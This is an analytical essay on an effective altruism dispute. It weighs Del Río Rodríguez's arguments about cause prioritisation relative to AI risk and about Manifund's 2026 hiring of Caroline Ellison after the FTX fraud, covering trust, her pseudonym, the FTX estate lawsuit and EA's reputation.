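This last point makes Del Río's lower estimate matter more than the factor of 4.5 suggests. A campaign whose benefits all arrive after the danger has passed keeps 10% of its value if the risk is 90%, and 80% if the risk is 20%, which is eight times as much. Its value relative to AI safety therefore rises by a factor of 8 × 4.5 = 36. The effect is smaller for bednets, which, as one commenter noted, last only about three years and so do much of their good soon. Even a factor of 36 is small compared with the range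 of plausible tractability estimates.

The sharpest objection in the comments was that the post addresses the wrong argument, since AI could leave the value of other work intact and still outweigh it because so much is at stake. The authors replied that they had not tried to assess the overall effectiveness of the causes, but doubted that AI always takes priority. They also gave cases where AI makes other work more valuable. For instance, if AI spreads the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, restricting the ingredients becomes a better investment.

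Del Río's estimate of one in five is high enough to make the outweighing argument worth taking seriously. To rank causes on that basis, he would also need to estimate how much of the risk extra money could remove, which he has never done.

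## Trust after FTX and the dispute over Caroline Ellison's job

A donor who has chosen a cause still has to trust somebody with the money. Many effective altruists don't trust Caroline Ellison and objected when Manifund, a small charity that helps donors fund projects, hired her, but Del Río defends the decision.

### The fraud

Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried founded before FTX. FTX's customers believed the exchange was holding their deposits for them, but Alameda could borrow the money almost without limit. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in mid-2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, and Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars of customers' money. Ellison also gave lenders misleading balance sheets. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX couldn't pay them, and both companies went bankrupt.

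The FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, had funded many EA projects, and William MacAskill had helped to run it. In *I'm less approving of the EA community now* (2022), a member wrote that they had become more cautious about the community's view of people, though they still supported EA's principles and planned to keep donating.

Ellison pleaded guilty in December 2022 and testified against Bankman-Fried the following year. He received 25 years in prison and she received two. In *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, Piancey (2026) dates her release to January 2026.

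### The job at Manifund

Manifund runs a website where people list projects and donors choose which to fund. It also offers regranting, in which a donor gives someone else a budget and lets them choose the grants. According to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, the FTX Future Fund pioneered this model. By September 2026 Manifund had given almost $20 million to nearly 500 projects, and its founder, Austin Chen, had been running it more or less alone.

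Chen and Carol (2026) announced the hire on 11 September in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*. "Carol" was the pseudonym Ellison had used with Manifund's users since starting a work trial on 13 July. She had gone full-time on 10 August. She described her work as technical infrastructure, operations, customer support and the newsletter.

Chen had liked Ellison's blog and invited her to Manifest 2026, a conference with close links to Manifund, where she asked about joining the team. He felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had funded his earlier company and the retreat that drew him into EA. He also believes in redemption, and thought Ellison had admitted her faults and served her time. He said Manifund was short of talent and Ellison knew about finance. She had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth five or six figures.

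By the next day the newsletter version of the announcement had 69 likes and 77 comments. One reader, Cate Hall, called the hire terrible judgment and expected it to damage other EA organisations too. Another, Electrace, thought most of Chen's reasons were personal, that anyone in the job should be able to build such a tool, and that Chen should have considered other candidates. Chen later explained that he was willing to consider an unpopular applicant with a conviction because of his debt to the Future Fund, but that he hired her because of the interview and work trial. This partly answers the complaint about personal reasons, but Chen couldn't tell from a trial of one candidate whether she was the best available.

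Zachary Robinson leads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences. Toon (2026) reports in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that Robinson wrote in response that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. Chen wrote on X that this "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not. Posting on the Forum as Austin, he called CEA's actions entirely reasonable and apologised for making its staff's lives harder.

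### Research and decisions

One opponent objected that Ellison would be deciding where significant sums go. Del Río Rodríguez replied that the announcement mentions only research into how to direct donations, and that someone who researches grants need not have authority to make them. He accepted that her recommendations could influence funding, perhaps a lot, but asked whether anyone had evidence that Ellison approved grants, or had put the question to Chen.

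There is some evidence that Ellison has authority at Manifund. On its website, she wrote "Approved!" under one regrantor's project and added that she was happy to trust regrantors' judgment. This approval looks close to a formality, since a regrantor had already backed the project. She also banned several accounts that appeared to belong to one applicant or to act for him, and warned him that Manifund would remove his project if it happened again. These examples don't show her choosing which causes to fund.

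The power to alter Manifund's accounts may be a more relevant worry than this one, because at Alameda Ellison helped to misuse customers' money and hid the firm's condition from its lenders. Austin Chen estimates that Manifund holds $6–8 million, most of it already assigned to particular donors or projects, and Ellison's best-known achievement there is a tool for checking the records. Chen invites people to inspect the charity's finances, data and source code, including Ellison's changes. That is a better safeguard than a narrow job description, provided that somebody outside Manifund does the inspecting.

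### Who else would hire her

Del Río also argued that Ellison had few alternatives. Opponents thought she could fill other paid roles, in EA or outside it. Del Río agreed that she was qualified for many, but thought very few EA organisations would offer her one, and asked for examples. He also cited press reports and the letters and memorandum that her lawyers sent to the court before sentencing as evidence that she had struggled to find even ordinary paid work. Some places had asked her to leave when they discovered who she was. The memorandum is a partisan source, since her lawyers were arguing for a light sentence, but it is plausible on this point.

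Ellison's shortage of job offers is a good reason to sympathise with her, but a weaker reason for a charity to employ her, since the charity exists to help other people. For the charity, the relevant comparison is with the next-best candidate. Chen estimates that Manifund moved about $10 million in a year when EA moved $1–10 billion. If Ellison made Manifund's grants 10% more valuable than the next-best candidate would, the gain would be $1 million a year. Bad publicity would cancel that gain if it reduced giving across EA by 0.1%, assuming EA moves $1 billion a year, or by 0.01% if it moves $10 billion.

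Chen offered these estimates to show that Manifund is a minor player and that its hiring doesn't represent EA. They also show why people who had no say in the hiring might object, because Manifund gets most of the benefit and everybody shares the harm. But nobody has measured the effect on donations, and it could be close to zero because much of the money comes from a few large funders, who may not care whom a small charity employs. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025.

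Robinson also complained that the hire was "a unilateral call" by Chen and Ellison. Effective altruists call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If twenty employers each judge whether hiring somebody would do more good than harm, and any one of them can go ahead alone, the one that does will usually be the most optimistic. Chen admired Ellison's writing and felt indebted to the Future Fund, so he may well have been that employer. In that case, Del Río's claim that hardly anyone else would have hired her is evidence against the decision, though weak evidence if the others feared the publicity and had no doubts about her work.

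### The catch-22

Del Río told Robinson he was presenting "a bit of a catch-22 scenario". If Ellison had to earn back trust, he asked, how was she supposed to do it, and how would anyone measure it? Would she need a decade of obscure good works, or could she take a job at a charity unconnected to EA? He listed what she had already done, including serving in soup kitchens, teaching adults to read, preparing tax returns for low-income people and sending books to prisoners. He agreed with another Forum user, Lorenzo Buonanno, that a low-paid support role at a small charity was a decent fit.

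He opened that reply with sympathy for the FTX harm that Robinson had suffered "up close". About six weeks after taking over CEA, Robinson wrote in a comment under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* that the year before had been a sprint as chief executive of Effective Ventures US. That organization was part of the charity group that then housed CEA and had taken FTX money.

Robinson left Ellison some options, because CEA withheld only its own platform. Manifund is still free to employ her, and she is free to work elsewhere. But he also held her acceptance of the job against her, on the grounds that she should have known it would harm others. Almost any visible job in EA would cause an outcry, so by this reasoning taking one would always set her back. Del Río has a point here. Robinson could answer that she should first rebuild trust outside EA, or at least consult the people who would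 share the harm, but he set no standard for her to meet.

Del Río's list is also weaker than it first appeared. When someone asked for his sources, he conceded that nothing in the public record shows Ellison volunteering after prison. He still thought it very likely that she had, but called this "purely" a personal belief.

### Whether she has learned

Del Río Rodríguez expects Ellison to be more careful than most people because of what she did. He first wrote that she would follow strict deontological rules and avoid anything even slightly grey. After a challenge, he narrowed this claim to the kinds of failure that ruined her. He now expects her to be exceptionally reluctant to lie, hide important facts or break the law, and unwilling to go against her conscience because of a charismatic boss or a clever argument about consequences.

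His main evidence is the opinion of Lewis Kaplan, the judge at both the trial and the sentencing. Kaplan had seen many cooperating witnesses in 30 years but "never seen one quite like Ms. Ellison", and could not remember catching her in an error. Del Río thinks Kaplan's experience makes him the better judge of character of the two. Kaplan's opinion is good evidence of her remorse and of her honesty under oath. It is weaker evidence about her conduct at work, where nobody cross-examines her and a lie doesn't risk a longer sentence. Kaplan also sent her to prison despite her cooperation.

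The pseudonym is more recent evidence, and it counts against Del Río's prediction. For two months, users and donors didn't know that the person helping them had pleaded guilty to fraud, which many of them would surely have considered important. Ellison said she didn't want a public announcement when Manifund might let her go a month later. Chen called it a "minor deception" but defended it, saying that famous people often work this way. It was much less serious than falsifying a balance sheet, and the two of them disclosed it themselves. But Ellison concealed something material with her boss's approval, and Del Río's known comments don't discuss it.

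Opponents also brought up Manifest, to which Austin Chen had previously invited Richard Hanania, a political commentator whose views on race offended many effective altruists. Critics saw the same poor judgment in both decisions. Chen felt "somewhat vindicated" about Hanania, who has since supported the Shrimp Welfare Project (an animal charity), defended immigration and criticised Trump, though Chen still finds some of his posts distasteful. Del Río replied that inviting objectionable speakers is very different from being willing to commit fraud.

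That is a fair defence of Ellison, but the Manifest example is mainly about Chen. By Del Río's account, Ellison went wrong by deferring to a persuasive superior. At Manifund she works for a founder who has almost no other staff and admits to mixed feelings about FTX. Someone with her history would be safer in an organisation where several people could overrule the boss.

When another commenter remained suspicious, Del Río called the suspicions overly cynical, but accepted that a billion-dollar fraud is a good reason for caution. He thought the two of them had started from "wildly different priors" and had too little evidence to settle the matter. He found one set of arguments in the thread convincing, but added "but then I would, wouldn't I?" He also admitted to being "very positively biased" towards Ellison after reading her blog and following the trial closely. He came to EA after FTX,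 so he had no part in the losses, and he cares little about public relations.

### The FTX grant

Del Río also conceded that Ellison would ideally have joined an organisation with no unresolved FTX business. In 2022 the Future Fund gave $500,000 to Manifold, Chen's prediction-market company, for a programme in which successful traders chose charities to receive donations. FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the estate added the charity now known as Manifund to the case, and it now seeks at least $1,508,000.

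Piancey sees nothing wrong with hiring a reformed criminal, but thinks hiring Ellison during the lawsuit calls Chen's judgment into question. The estate collects money for FTX's creditors, who lost it partly because of Ellison. Del Río answers that being in litigation doesn't prove bad faith. Chen's account partly supports him. Chen says that most of the grant went to charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, $38,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $27,000 to Rethink Priorities, and that he offered to return what was left.

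The case could bankrupt Manifund regardless of who works there. Chen puts its unrestricted assets at about $400,000, enough to operate for three to six months. The estate's full claim is nearly four times that amount. For comparison, Chen mentions that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, returned about $1.7 million, or 40%, of the $4.2 million it had received from the Future Fund. At the same rate, Manifund would return $200,000 of a $500,000 grant, which is half of its unrestricted assets.

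Chen was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the case. He seemed willing to repay more than a settlement required if the community would then endorse a role for Ellison, but he feared that most people would avoid Manifund even after full repayment. He added that it depended partly on Ellison's plans.

### Two tendencies in EA

Del Río answered the criticism of Manifest by dividing EA into a camp concerned with reputation, which he labels "Classic EA™", and a Rationalist-influenced camp that he leans towards. On this account, the dispute over Ellison's job is partly about temperament. That fits some of the participants, since CEA has to protect the movement's reputation and its head opposed the hire, while Del Río is indifferent to publicity and supported it.

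People may be concerned about Ellison for reasons other than image, however. The member who became more cautious in 2022 worried that the community was bad at judging people. A strict truth-seeker could share that worry, and could object to the pseudonym more strongly than a publicist would.

Del Río's division also combines an attitude to reputation with a choice of causes, though a person can hold one without the other. Jacobin divides EA by cause alone, into a short-term side that funds things like malaria nets and a long-term side dominated by AI safety. It reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, while about $150 million, or 18%, went to global health and development. If the movement's biggest funder gives most of its money to long-term and existential risks, an interest in AI no longer puts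 someone outside mainstream EA.

People who worry about AI also have reasons to protect EA's reputation, especially if they want governments to listen to them. Jacobin illustrates its attack on AI safety funding with a photograph of Ellison leaving court, and says that Manifund hired her "against considerable uproar". The article argues that AI safety is neither tractable nor neglected, citing the lack of a technical plan and Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The valuation is poor evidence that AI safety isn't neglected, because money invested in an AI company is not money spent on making AI safe. But readers may be less likely to notice this flaw if their introduction to the subject comes with a picture of a convicted fraudster. So the hire harms the reputation of the cause that Del Río associates with his own side.

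### Hostility from Washington

Del Río told Robinson that the US administration seemed "rather keen on maligning the movement", and sympathised with how hard it was to avoid more bad publicity at such a time. In another comment, he guessed that many effective altruists, perhaps including some leaders, welcome the hostility. He supposed they think it makes EA visible and marks it as opposed to Trump just when Republicans are likely to lose the midterms and possibly the next election cycle. He supposed they also think it makes EA more attractive to young people on the left, whom they consider better recruits than people on the right.

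He doesn't seem to share this optimism, and he names nobody who does, so his remark is best read as a suspicion. The strategy would be risky because a movement that one party regards as an enemy will have trouble influencing policy whenever that party governs. Opposing Trump also wouldn't be enough to win over the left. The socialist magazine Jacobin, for example, describes EA as an insular subculture that has become "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few.
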